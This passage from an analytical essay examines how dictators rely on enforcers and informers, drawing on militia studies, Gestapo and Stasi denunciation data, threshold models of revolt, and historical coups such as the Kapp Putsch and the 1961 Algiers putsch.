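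Defenders of the check can reply that no ruler would run such risks unless he thought refusal was fairly likely. This argument is weaker when the substitute is cheap. At 50 Egyptian pounds a head, 5,000 baltagiya would have cost Mubarak about $43,000 a day, which would have been worth paying even if he saw only a 1 percent chance that it would save him, so we could infer little from the payment about how much he feared refusal. Al-Bashir took a much more expensive precaution when he armed a rival general and let him control gold mines, but he did so mainly to guard against a coup.

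### What would show that rulers feared refusal

*Risk mitigation, regime security, and militias* (Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell 2016) argues that militias offset coup risks as "substitutes for unreliable regular forces", supply information and efficiency, and distance the government from controversial violence. Its statistical analysis of data from 1981 to 2005 supports this mix of motives. But a ruler can fear a coup without doubting that soldiers would shoot when ordered, so this is at best indirect evidence of such doubt.

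Each motive should leave somewhat different traces:

| Why the ruler uses militias | When or where he should use them | What their use should look like |
|---|---|---|
| He fears soldiers will refuse | After units waver, or where soldiers come from the same community as the crowd | He goes back to soldiers once he finds units he trusts |
| He wants to deny responsibility | Where voters, donors or journalists can see | Policemen and soldiers may take part out of uniform |
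| He lacks men or local knowledge | In remote areas and during insurgencies | Militias work beside the army |
| He fears a coup | After a plot, even if the streets are quiet | Militias guard him and answer to him personally |

Some of the best evidence that governments use militias for deniability comes from Colombia. *The Blame Game*, a study of Colombian municipalities from 1997 to 2006, finds that militias committed a larger share of the violence where people in surrounding areas were better able to monitor it, as measured by their access to radio. The effect was stronger where those neighbours had voted for the incumbent, as we would expect if leaders feared losing their own supporters. If publicity only made soldiers more reluctant to kill, it would be harder to explain why the neighbours' votes mattered. But Colombia held competitive elections, and a dictator has less reason to care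 what voters think.

Other evidence suggests that governments with militias often have willing soldiers too. ACLED, a project that records political violence, notes that South Sudan's army reportedly killed up to a thousand Nuer civilians in late 2013, while militias were also active there. ACLED's analysis of the Syrian war found that the army was present at 99 percent of the events involving pro-government militias in 2017 and 2018. By then the militias were mostly supplementing the army. These later data don't explain why Assad turned to militias in 2011, when he was facing crowds and his conscripts were deserting.

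Eck (2015), in *Repression by Proxy*, finds that governments are more likely to hand control of territory to militias after purging the army. She argues that purges damage the army's intelligence and organisation, and that militias with local knowledge make up for the loss. But rulers usually purge officers they distrust, so fear of disobedience could also explain the pattern.

The militia database includes a more direct measure. Carey and Mitchell (2022), in *Pro-Government Militias Database Version 2.1 Codebook*, list nine possible advantages of militias over regular forces, one of which is that the military was unwilling to use violence, or excessive violence. They record an advantage only when a source gives it as the reason for using the militia, and warn that many values are missing. A count of these cases would therefore miss rulers who kept their doubts about the army private, and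 it wouldn't show whether a ruler used the militia before or only after the army refused.

The most convincing evidence of why a ruler used militias would be orders and internal reports from when he was choosing whom to send. Fear that soldiers would refuse orders would be the obvious explanation if commanders reported that a unit was wavering and then asked for militiamen to replace it, but not if they sent militiamen to towns where they considered the garrison loyal. Syria may be the best place to look, because investigators smuggled out many security files during the war and many more became accessible after Assad fled.

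## Informers and voluntary denunciation

Rulers need information as well as armed men, because police have to know whom to arrest. Ordinary citizens often supply it through denunciations, which are voluntary reports to the authorities about other people. Where people denounce each other readily, the number of police is a poor guide to a regime's reach, since officers who act on tips don't have to watch everybody.

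The Gestapo is the best-studied example. Greitens's ratio of one officer for about 2,000 people describes the force around 1940, after it had grown much larger. In 1935 Prussia had one officer for every 25,000 people, according to Mallmann's *Social Penetration and Police Action*. *Denunciations Aid Understaffed Police* (2009) reports that 22 officials in Würzburg covered a region of more than 840,000 people, or about 38,000 each.

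Those officials had little chance of finding out what people did at home. In the summer of 1942 Maria von Lingen, a countess in Silesia, left her radio tuned to the BBC, which was illegal for Germans to listen to, when she went to Italy. Her housekeeper, nanny and kitchen maid discovered it, according to *Judge Thy Neighbor* (Waxman 2019), a review of a book on denunciation.

### How Gestapo cases began

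Most Gestapo files burned, some in bombing and some because the regime destroyed them. About 70,000 survived in Düsseldorf, 19,000 in Würzburg and 12,000 in Speyer, according to Times Higher Education's *The Gestapo*. The sociologist Reinhard Mann drew a sample of 825 from Düsseldorf and recorded what had set off each case. Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, gives these results:

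| What started the case | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Report from the public | 213 | 26% |
| Other police and surveillance bodies | 139 | 17% |
| The Gestapo's own observations and its informers | 127 | 15% |
| Statements under interrogation | 110 | 13% |
| Local and state authorities | 57 | 7% |
| Nazi organisations | 52 | 6% |
| Companies | 24 | 3% |
| Not recorded | 103 | 13% |

Mann thought that the public had really started at least a third of the cases. Local party branches passed on what residents had told them, and many files open with a stock phrase that hides the source of the information. Half of the recorded reports were oral, and a person could denounce a neighbour by mentioning him to a party member collecting for charity.

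The share was higher for offences committed in private. In the Würzburg files that the historian Robert Gellately studied, 45 of 84 investigations of "racial defilement" (sexual relations between Jews and non-Jews) began with a denunciation. Mallmann cites studies of four areas where private reports led to 55 to 80 percent of charges for such relationships, critical remarks about the regime, listening to foreign radio and forbidden contact with foreigners. Gellately's data on friendships between Germans and Polish workers, which the University of Oregon reproduces, include no cases that the Gestapo discovered by direct observation.

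Historians disagree about whether Germans denounced each other often, but the figures they cite imply similar rates. Evans (2007), in *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany*, calls denunciation extremely rare and points to Lippe, a district of 176,000 people that produced between three and 51 denunciations a year. Mallmann finds a widespread willingness to inform, noting that 17,168 people were reported in 1937 under a single law, the one against critical remarks. That is roughly one denunciation for every 4,000 people nationally, compared with one for every 3,500 in Lippe's worst year.

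Even such a low rate of denunciation can keep a small police force busy. If it applied in Würzburg's region, the 22 officials would have received about 210 reports a year under this one law, or nearly ten each.

### What the police found for themselves

Gellately concluded from evidence like this that Nazi Germany was largely "self-policing". The historian Eric Johnson used Gestapo files from Krefeld and court files from Cologne to correct that picture. *Policing Nazi Germany* (Hubbard-Hall, 2018) summarises his finding that Gestapo officers were brutal and took more initiative than Gellately allowed. In Johnson's account, they themselves hunted Jews, communists and other chosen enemies, but often treated ordinary Germans leniently over a joke or a careless remark.

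Mann's table is compatible with this, because most of his cases began in some other way. Counting cases also gives a denunciation over a joke the same weight as the discovery of an underground network whose members were killed. Denunciation could therefore start many cases and still account for a smaller part of the terror.

Neighbours were of little use against organised resistance, since its members took care to hide from them. In 1937 Heinrich Müller, later head of the Gestapo, told colleagues that "the fight against communism comes to a standstill when we have no informers", meaning people the police had recruited inside the opposition. Many were communists who agreed to work for the Gestapo after arrest, to get out of detention or avoid it.

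Mallmann thinks these recruits were few. The Nuremberg-Fürth office had 80 to 100 of them for 2.7 million people, Frankfurt about 100, and Saarbrücken 50 in 1939. In all three places officers outnumbered informers. But Hubbard-Hall, who published a study of the Gestapo's spies in 2009 under the name Claire Hall, argues that paid informers left the force less thinly spread than Gellately and others had supposed. Evans reports from Hubbard-Hall's research on Koblenz and Trier that the Gestapo used paid informers extensively. It also kept a register of unpaid informers, about a third of whom belonged to the Nazi Party or its affiliates, and went back to them repeatedly.

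Part of this disagreement may be about whom to count as an agent. A barber who reports a customer once is a denouncer, but one whom an officer visits every month is closer to an agent, even if he is unpaid.

Recruited informers could also fail the police by only pretending to cooperate, and the evidence of this from the Gestapo is unusually good. Some informers whom the Gestapo had blackmailed used the role as cover to keep meeting their old comrades almost legally. In 1942 the Düsseldorf office complained of a "frightening dearth" of reports and suspected that some branches had almost lost contact with left-wing circles. The next year it had informers in only 107 of the 155 larger slave-labour camps in its region, and Mallmann guesses that fewer than half the camps had informers who really reported.

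### East Germany's registered informers

The Stasi relied on recruited informers far more heavily than the Gestapo did. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs's count, around 189,000 registered informers in a country of 16.4 million. That is one informer for every 87 people, compared with one for every 27,000 or more in Nuremberg-Fürth.

A Stasi officer usually began by looking for someone with access to a group that interested him, such as a parish, a theatre or a university department. He secretly investigated the candidate, sometimes for months, and then arranged a conversation. A recruit normally signed a pledge, chose a cover name and met his officer regularly, often in a borrowed flat. The Stasi's rules allowed officers to appeal to political conviction or personal advantage, or to use compromising material. In their files, officers cited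 conviction much more often than pressure, though they had an interest in doing so.

Many people refused to become informers and suffered little for it. One way to avoid recruitment was to tell friends that they had been approached, because an informer is useless once everyone knows about them.

Stasi officers decided whom to recruit as informers and what to ask them. Voluntary denouncers choose whom to report and when, so what the police learn depends on the denouncers' own quarrels. The Stasi could direct its informers toward a particular church group, but it needed some 12,000 to 13,000 officers to find and supervise them.

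East Germans also made unsolicited reports. *Politische Denunziation in der DDR* points out that researchers have mostly studied the registered informers and neglected other ways of cooperating with the authorities. The contrast with Nazi Germany may look sharper than it was, because historians of the Stasi had a card index of agents to work from, while historians of the Gestapo looked for volunteers.

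### Why people inform

Mann could identify a motive in 130 of the 213 denunciations he studied. Of those, 80 (62 percent) were attempts to settle private conflicts, and 50 appeared to come from loyalty to the regime. Quarrels between residents of the same building were the largest group of private cases, ahead of family disputes. Many of the accusers knew their accusations were false.

In 1935 a caller told the Düsseldorf Gestapo that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. Officers found it in his sofa and arrested him and his wife. The caller was the wife's lover, who had written the leaflet and planted it to get rid of her husband. He hadn't expected the police to arrest her too, and he called again to clear them. A court sentenced the caller to two and a half years in prison.

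Private motives could be just as deadly as political ones. Mallmann describes a judge in Frankfurt who was friendly with two Jewish girls. His wife was jealous and asked the Gestapo to send them east. The office had no record of the girls as Jews until her request, and it put them on the next transport.

The regime disliked many of the denunciations it received. Two days after the war began, Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police, said that people who made unjustified or exaggerated reports for personal reasons would be warned or, in malicious cases, sent to a concentration camp. Gestapo officers often complained angrily in their files about wasted days. But they still detained a quarter of the people reported for private reasons, for three days on average, before dropping the matter, so even a worthless denunciation could make the neighbors more careful.

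*Judge Thy Neighbor* (Bergemann 2019) compares Nazi Germany, the early Spanish Inquisition and Russia under the first Romanov tsars, and argues that people's motives for denouncing others depend on what the authorities offer. Where the authorities reward reports or punish silence, people denounce others for gain or to protect themselves. Inquisitors, for example, offered lighter penalties to heretics who came forward in time but expected them to name others, and Russian law made it a crime to conceal insults to the tsar. Where such incentives are missing, people more often act on grudges. Either way, Bergemann argues, denunciation helps the authorities control people by using participants' local interests, without needing their loyalty.

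Nazi Germany combined voluntary denunciation with a limited legal duty to report and rewards for informing. Mallmann stresses that there was no general legal duty to report offences, and that the leadership dropped a plan to punish people who kept silent. But a 1937 law obliged civil servants to report threats to the state or the party, and USHMM's *Request for the Investigation of Professor Hans Peters* notes that the system rewarded people who informed on opponents. Germans could also hope to get the homes and property of Jews whom the state had driven out.

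Belief still mattered to some denouncers. In Augsburg 42 percent of them were party members, according to Evans, though party members could also act on grudges. Fear was clearest as a motive among the twenty or so Jewish "catchers" in Berlin, who tracked down other Jews in hiding in the hope of saving themselves and their families from deportation. They had too little choice for their work to count as voluntary.

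### Russia since 2022

In March 2022, just after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia made it an offence to "discredit" its armed forces or to spread false information about them, and denunciations have contributed to some of the prosecutions. Pupils recorded Irina Gen, a teacher in Penza, criticising the war, and a court gave her a five-year suspended sentence for spreading false information. In November 2024 a Moscow court sentenced Nadezhda Buyanova, a 68-year-old paediatrician, to five and a half years in prison for the same offence. A patient's mother, whose former husband had died fighting in Ukraine, had accused her of calling Russian soldiers legitimate targets. Buyanova denied saying this.

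The most reliable counts are of prosecutions. OVD-Info, a Russian rights group, has recorded thousands of cases under the new laws, but the total doesn't show how many began with a private report, because police also find offenders by reading social media and detaining people at protests. Counts of complaints don't show how many people inform, because a few people can write a great many. One woman, who calls herself Anna Korobkova, told the BBC in 2023 that she had sent more than a thousand since the invasion.

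### Whom the ruler still depends on

Denouncers carry no weapons and need not hate their victims or see what happens to them. They are also easy to replace. Suppose ten neighbours can hear a man's forbidden radio, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting him. The chance that at least one reports him is 65 percent. It falls to 61 percent if one of the ten would never inform, and to 41 percent if five would never inform. Nobody else can see a neighbour's decision to stay silent, so it doesn't encourage others to do the same, as a marine's refusal to fire can.

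One person's silence can still save a life, even when it would not weaken the government. Helene Schwärzel recognised Carl Goerdeler, a leader of the failed plot against Hitler in July 1944, at a country inn and reported him at once. Mallmann argues that nobody would have prosecuted her for not reporting him. Goerdeler was executed, and he might have escaped if she had said nothing.

Evans's main objection to the idea of a self-policing society is that Germans' denunciations would have been meaningless if the authorities hadn't acted on them. *National and Regional Foundations, 1933–1945* explains that the Gestapo could order an execution, lock someone up without trial or dismiss the case. The same complaint about a neighbour could end in a warning or a death, depending on the officer and on who the neighbour was.

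A ruler whose subjects inform on each other still needs enforcers, but he needs fewer of them, and a small force is easier to fill with reliable men. This supports the sceptics. But Evans shows that the whole apparatus was much larger than the Gestapo. By the start of the war the Nazi Party had about two million block wardens, deputies and assistants, roughly one for every 40 people, who watched their neighbours and could get those neighbours' welfare benefits stopped. The regime also needed judges and prosecutors, and in Prussia in 1933 it removed or transferred only about 300 of some 45,000 judges, prosecutors and officials for political reasons. Most of these people went along, though they were a different group from the soldiers on whom defenders of the enforcer check usually rely.

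The sceptics' case is weaker where a regime faces open revolt. The Stasi's informers kept reporting on the opposition through the autumn of 1989, but their reports were of little use to leaders who would not order an attack on it. That December, citizens began occupying the Stasi's district offices, and its armed officers let them in.

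## Whether revolts fail for want of coordination or want of defectors

Many dictatorships may be safe because people who hate the government can't find one another or agree on a day to act. Soldiers then never face a crowd, so it matters little whether they would fire on one. When a neighbour reports a man for planning a march, for example, the police can stop the march without anybody having to decide whether to shoot.

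Large uprisings are rare. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, find that a major peaceful campaign began in only 3.8 percent of the years that countries spent under dictatorship between 1946 and 2010. Nearly 60 percent of autocratic regimes never faced one. That could happen even if every regime were equally at risk. With a 3.8 percent risk each year, a dictatorship that lasted 14 years would have a 58 percent chance of never facing a major campaign. The puzzle is why the yearly risk is so low.

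### Tullock's paradox

Gordon Tullock's answer, in *The paradox of revolution* (1971), was the argument that Caplan borrowed, that joining a revolt is a bad bargain for almost everyone. The difference between what a citizen gets by joining and what he gets by staying at home can be written as:

Δp·G + (p + Δp)·R − (1 − p − Δp)·F − q·J + E

Here G is what a better government would be worth to him, p is the revolt's chance of success without him, and Δp is how much he would add to that chance. R is the private reward rebels receive if they win, such as a government post, and F is the punishment if they lose. q is his chance of being injured, J is the harm the injury would do him, and E is the excitement of taking part.

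In a country of millions, Δp is almost zero. Without it, the expression becomes p·R − (1 − p)·F − q·J + E, which no longer includes G. How badly the government treats people then has no direct effect on whether they revolt, so a revolution that nearly everyone wants may attract only people who hope for a post or enjoy the danger.

The enforcers, however, affect most of what remains. Suppose R is $500, F is $2,000, J is $4,000 and E is zero. If people expect the troops to obey, p might be 10 percent and q 5 percent, and joining yields $50 − $1,800 − $200, a loss of $1,950. If they expect the troops to refuse, p might be 90 percent and q 1 percent, and joining yields $450 − $200 − $40, a gain of $210.

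Tullock's theory doesn't easily explain revolts in which huge numbers of people take part with no prospect of a post. In *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, Apolte (2016) argues that Tullock overlooked revolutions that people bring about unintentionally through acts that take little effort or risk. Signing a petition or joining a march that already fills the street may be such an act, and enough of them can bring down a government. Apolte still accepts Tullock's conclusion that we can't infer the chance of a successful uprising from how deprived people are.

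The political scientist Susanne Lohmann disputes the claim that self-interested people would never revolt for the sake of a better government. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), she imagines ten people who can overthrow a regime if at least three of them take part. Success is worth 1 to each person. Each knows what she would lose by joining, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She joins if that loss is smaller than the chance that exactly two of the other nine will join, because her choice decides the outcome only in that case.

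This game has three equilibria, meaning sets of expectations that come true if everyone holds them. In the first, nobody joins. In the second, each person joins with 3.6 percent probability, and the revolt succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time. In the third, each joins with 28 percent probability, and the revolt succeeds about 57 percent of the time. The people and their grievances are the same in all three, and only their expectations of one another differ.

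Lohmann acknowledges that such models struggle to explain crowds of hundreds of thousands, in which one person is very unlikely to be decisive. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, citing surveys of people in Leipzig, thinks protesters overestimate their own influence. Lohmann objects that the interviews took place in late 1990, when the protesters already knew they had won. Opp replied that surveys reveal more about protesters' attitudes than her model does, since he considers its assumptions unrealistic. But people's memories of a successful revolution are weak evidence of what they expected before it.

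### Hidden opinions and thresholds

The economist Timur Kuran offered a different explanation in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). Like Tullock, he assumes that a citizen ignores his own tiny effect on the outcome. But Kuran adds that people find it unpleasant to pretend to support a government they dislike, which he calls preference falsification. Supporting the opposition becomes more rewarding as the opposition grows, so each person has a threshold size of opposition at which pretending becomes worse than speaking out.

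Suppose ten people live in each of two towns, and each person will march if at least a certain number of others are already marching:

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the first town | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold in the second town | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose two towns have ten people each, and each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be marching before they will join. In both towns A's threshold is zero, C's is two, D's is three, and so on up to J's, which is nine. B's is two in the first town and one in the second. In the first town A marches alone, because B and C each need to see two others marching and see only one. In the second town B joins A, C joins them both, and so on until all ten are marching. The average threshold is 4.6 in the first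 town and 4.5 in the second, so secret police who knew both averages exactly still couldn't tell which town was about to revolt. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) used such thresholds to explain riots, in which people with a threshold of zero act as instigators.

This helps explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. Kuran notes that in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini himself told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. In Kuran's model, growing discontent can't start a revolution by itself. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population wants complete change, but nobody says so because nobody else does.

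Kuran also gives some people's public stances more weight than others'. A lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district, so a small but influential group could carry out a revolution. If a few officers have that much influence, a lack of defectors and a lack of coordination can be the same problem.

The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, since nobody can observe thresholds in advance. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, adds that people probably respond more to friends than to strangers in a distant city, and that simulating such networks doesn't show the theory is right. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* simulates Kuran's theory on a computer and produces the rare but sweeping cascades he describes. It also finds that the likelihood of a cascade depends on how much citizens know about what others are doing.

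People may also not revolt because few of them want a different government, in which case neither loyal soldiers nor poor coordination is needed to explain the calm. Even then the government isn't completely safe, because in Kuran's model people who lean towards it may still join the opposition once the opposition looks strong enough.

### Leipzig's Mondays

Half a million East Germans took part in the revolt of June 1953, according to Lohmann, but there were no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. This looks like a coordination problem, but people also remembered that Soviet tanks had crushed the revolt.

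The protests of 1989 had a fixed time and place because people gathered after Monday prayers at a church in central Leipzig. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991, which came in five cycles. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which people's public acts reveal what they privately know and so influence others. In her theory, observers compare turnout with what they expected, and they learn little when known radicals protest and much more when people with moderate views do.

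Turnout in Leipzig suggests that people feared the police but didn't wait until it was safe to march. The crowd grew from several thousand on 25 September to about 70,000 on 9 October, before anyone knew that the security forces would hold back. After they did, turnout rose to more than 300,000 on 6 November. The early growth fits the coordination explanation, because each Monday showed people how many others were willing to march. The later growth fits both explanations, because the authorities' restraint on 9 October made marching safer and the size of that day's crowd showed how widespread discontent was.

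An experiment in Hong Kong complicates the idea that people join when they expect others to. Before a march in 2016, the economist Davide Cantoni and his colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, as if they were leaving the job to others. But nobody expected soldiers to shoot at this march, so the students had less need of the protection a large crowd gives. Thresholds like those in the ten-person example may matter most where enforcers are dangerous.

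### Soldiers have thresholds too

A soldier who refuses an order alone risks a court martial or worse, but he may be safe if his whole battalion refuses with him. His choice depends on what he expects other soldiers to do. *Power Lies Trembling*, an essay reviewing three books, uses Kuran's thresholds to extend the same logic from a model of coups to social behaviour in general.

The two sets of thresholds affect each other. Suppose a soldier is guarding the first town, where A marches alone, and the townspeople count his open refusal as one more marcher. If he refuses, B and C see the equivalent of two others and join, and soon all ten are marching, so his refusal has the same effect as lowering B's threshold did.

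Suppose the soldier will refuse only if he sees at least two marchers. He and B wait for each other, so A marches alone. The revolt fails because it has neither a second marcher nor a first defector, and either would be enough to start it. If the soldier would refuse on seeing one marcher, the town would rise. But if he and his comrades would never refuse, even the ten people who march in the second town would face gunfire.

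Officers can influence far more people than an ordinary marcher, because a colonel who changes sides may bring a thousand armed men with him. Soldiers also find it harder than protesters to learn what their comrades think, since mutinous talk is a crime and political officers or informers may be listening. Rulers try to keep both soldiers and protesters uncertain. When Iran's authorities cut off the internet in January 2026, they made it harder for protesters to learn about other marches and for soldiers to learn about other units.

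### What loyal forces do to protest

Chin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that enforcers' loyalty affects whether people protest at all. They can't observe loyalty, which is a state of mind, so they measure how far a ruler has personalised his security forces, meaning that he has brought them under his own control and filled them with his own people. Their score, as the supplement to *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* explains, combines answers to five questions about the ruler:

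- Has he created a paramilitary force, presidential guard or other new security force that is loyal to him?
- Does he personally control the security apparatus or political police?
- Does he decide appointments to high office or give such posts to relatives? This counts only if he came to power with military backing.
- Has he imprisoned or killed officers from other groups without a reasonably fair trial?
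- Does he promote officers for their loyalty or for belonging to his own group?

The score runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.47. It describes each regime on 1 January, so a ruler's reaction to protests later that year can't affect it.

When the score is one standard deviation higher, about 0.29, the yearly chance that a major peaceful campaign begins is 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower. The average chance is 3.8 percent, so the difference is between a third and a half. Over ten years, a ruler with an average yearly risk would have a 32 percent chance of facing such a campaign, compared with about 20 percent if the yearly risk were 1.6 points lower. The estimate changes little when the researchers account for lasting differences between regimes or add any of 40 other variables.

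The score may still partly reflect how much opposition the ruler already faced. A ruler with weak opponents can purge officers without much risk, and those opponents would rarely organise a large campaign anyway, which would exaggerate the effect. But a ruler who expects protests may also promote loyalists just before they begin, which would hide some of it.

Chin and colleagues offer two reasons why loyal forces face fewer uprisings, and in both the enforcers help create the coordination problem. These forces may break up opposition groups while they are small, as in Turkmenistan in 1995, when the authorities dispersed protests of a few hundred people. People may also stay away from protests because they expect loyal forces to shoot and expect others to stay away for the same reason.

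Forces with high scores also repress more once a campaign begins. Chin and colleagues examined 181 campaigns in 81 countries and compared state violence during each campaign with the previous three years. The effect is large in a campaign's first year and fades to roughly nothing by the fifth, though just over half of campaigns last only one year. A few willing gunmen can be enough to stop thousands of people from acting together. A former mercenary who served under one of Gaddafi's sons in Libya in 2011 said that his unit would kill three or four people at the front of a crowd and the rest would run.

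Defections are nevertheless more likely in personalised forces when a large protest takes place. Chin and colleagues explain that favouring some units alienates others, whose officers have less to lose if the ruler falls. Such a ruler may therefore face fewer crises but be in more danger during each one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people may rise against such a ruler only when they already have reason to doubt the loyalty of some of his units.

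### Which constraint binds

Dictators often survive after large crowds have formed, so a lack of coordination can't be all that protects them. In the dataset that Chin and colleagues use, 152 of 327 major peaceful uprisings between 1945 and 2013 (46 percent) achieved their aims. The rate is higher, at 66 percent, in an older dataset of 99 campaigns, probably because successful uprisings are better remembered. So at least a third of movements that had brought thousands of people together failed, and some of them faced armies that obeyed orders.

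Coordination and defection may also partly substitute for each other. Izhogin and Korotayev's *Impact of the Split of Elites on the Success of Unarmed Revolutionary Episodes* finds that when only one kind of elite split, unarmed uprisings early this century succeeded only if the protesters were politically diverse. A broad coalition mattered almost as much as a split in the elite. A ruler may therefore survive losing some supporters if his opponents are narrow or divided.

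In ordinary years, lack of coordination is probably the main obstacle to revolt. But people fail to coordinate partly because policemen obey orders that few of them find hard to carry out. Two officers can arrest an organiser at home, whereas stopping a march of 100,000 may take thousands of men who are prepared to kill. Soldiers who would refuse to fire on the march may never be ordered to, because the police arrested its organisers months earlier.

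Once a large crowd has gathered, a shortage of defectors matters more than a lack of coordination, and a single unit's decision can settle the outcome. People who stay home because they expect the police to shoot are also responding to enforcers' loyalty, even if the police haven't fired in years. Counting shootings or refusals therefore understates how much a ruler depends on his enforcers, and it is a poor measure of how much they restrain him.

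### Evidence that could separate the two

Protest turnout after soldiers visibly refuse orders can help separate the explanations. If fear of loyal troops was keeping people at home, turnout should jump after a refusal, even where the opposition has no new leaders or organisation. In Manila in 1986, the huge crowd gathered after Enrile and Ramos had broken with Marcos, but it came partly because a cardinal had told people on the radio where to go, which solved their coordination problem at the same time.

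When soldiers refuse orders, protest becomes safer, and people also learn that others, including some with guns, have turned against the ruler. These two effects are hard to tell apart, but location might help. A mutiny 300 miles away shows people that discontent has spread but doesn't make their own garrison any less dangerous. If troops leave a town because of a border dispute, protest there becomes safer, but nobody learns what soldiers think. Protests that spread after distant mutinies would suggest that people had mainly lacked information about one another. Protests in towns that had merely lost their garrisons would suggest that people had mainly feared the troops.

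Football matches, funerals and religious festivals gather crowds on dates that nobody chose for political reasons, and they don't affect the loyalty of the police. If protests often start at these events even where the police are known to be loyal, people had probably lacked a time and place to meet, but if they start only where the police are wavering, fear is the better explanation.

Researchers would need dated records of refusals and of turnout in particular towns. The dataset on disloyalty that Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues published in 2026 may help with the refusals. Researchers would also need to know when ordinary people heard about them, since a mutiny can't bring people into the street if they don't know it happened. That will be harder to establish, because rulers try to keep such news quiet.

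## Seizing power, keeping power and committing atrocities

Even a ruler whose soldiers never have to fire on a crowd had to take power first, and he may later want his enforcers to kill people who aren't protesting at all. These acts put different demands on soldiers and police:

| | Seizing power | Keeping power | Committing atrocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people must act | Dozens to a few thousand | Police every day, thousands of soldiers in a crisis | Hundreds to tens of thousands |
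| How fast | Hours or days | Days or weeks in a crisis | Weeks to years |
| How clear the illegality is | Often clear, unless the plotter already holds office | Unclear, since the orders come from the recognised government | Unclear to the killers, since the state approves |
| Who the victims are | Politicians and rival officers | Fellow citizens, sometimes the soldiers' own relatives | Usually a group that the state has already set apart |

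A coup plotter has only a few hours, so a battalion that stays in its barracks can ruin his plan before he can find another battalion. An official who organises killings over two years can excuse reluctant men and use the rest. A soldier has a reason to refuse a clearly illegal order, but the illegality protects him only if a court or parliament he trusts is still working.

### Why most officers wait

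Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants in coups. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game among officers. Each wants to end up on the winning side, and few want to fight other soldiers, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will work and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

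Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain, often by capturing a radio station and announcing that they have already won. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, compares this to surrounding a hesitant member of parliament with people who tell him everyone else will vote their way.

An invented example shows why staying out of a coup is so attractive to an officer. Suppose he gains 2 if he backs the winning side, loses 10 if he backs the losing side, and neither gains nor loses if he stays out. If he thinks the coup has a chance p of succeeding, joining it is worth 2p − 10(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 83 percent. Resisting is worth 2(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive only when p is below 17 percent. Between those figures, he does best to stay out.

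If he believes in the constitution, and resisting is worth an extra 2 to him whether or not it works, he will resist whenever p is below 33 percent. His principles make him more likely to fight, but plotters can still keep him in barracks by convincing him that they have an even chance of succeeding.

Rank matters because senior officers can shape expectations more easily. By Singh's count, roughly two thirds of coup attempts from the top of the military succeeded, compared with less than a third of those from the bottom. His detailed evidence is narrower than his dataset and comes mainly from Ghana, which had ten coups or attempts between 1967 and 1981, according to Lawfare. His final chapter covers the Soviet Union.

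Coup plotters who convince others that they will succeed need help from very few soldiers. In Libya in 1969, a group of mostly junior officers around Muammar Gaddafi took the main cities within hours while the king was abroad. In Niger in 2023, the presidential guard detained the president, and the army command endorsed the coup the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. The guard did not need other soldiers' help to remove the elected president, whatever those soldiers thought of him.

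In South Korea's coup of 12 December 1979, Major General Chun Doo-hwan and a group of fellow officers seized the main command structures, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea revokes military honors awarded to officials involved in 1979 coup*. Some soldiers resisted. Kim O-rang and Jeong Seon-yeop died fighting the rebels, and the government approved posthumous medals for them in June 2026, according to the Korean news agency Newspim. Their resistance didn't stop Chun, who ruled until 1988.

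### Berlin, Algiers and Moscow

In March 1920 the German government ordered a naval brigade of about 5,000 men to disband. The brigade marched into Berlin instead, with the support of General Walther von Lüttwitz, and installed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The defence minister, Gustav Noske, had asked his generals to defend the government. Nearly all of them refused, reportedly because they didn't want German troops to fire on other German troops, and their refusal helped the plotters.

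Civilians defeated Kapp. The government fled and called a general strike, which about 12 million workers joined. Senior civil servants wouldn't carry out his instructions, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He resigned after four days. Within weeks, the army that had refused to fight the brigade suppressed a workers' uprising in the Ruhr, killing hundreds of people.

Soldiers did more to defeat the coup in Algiers. On the night of 21 April 1961, four retired French generals who opposed Algerian independence took the city with about a thousand Foreign Legion paratroopers. France had more than 400,000 troops in Algeria, and many senior commanders avoided taking sides, as Singh's theory would predict. On 23 April President Charles de Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding every soldier to obey the plotters. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios. Many stayed in barracks or worked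 slowly, and some detained their own officers. Pilots flew transport planes to France so that the generals couldn't use them. The coup collapsed within two days of the broadcast.

The same army had used torture widely in Algeria. General Jacques Pâris de Bollardière asked to give up his command in 1957 because of it, and the army confined him to a fortress for 60 days after he publicly supported a critic, but the torture continued. In 1961 the president told soldiers to disobey, whereas those who objected to torture were opposing a practice their superiors tolerated, and its victims were mostly Algerians suspected of rebellion.

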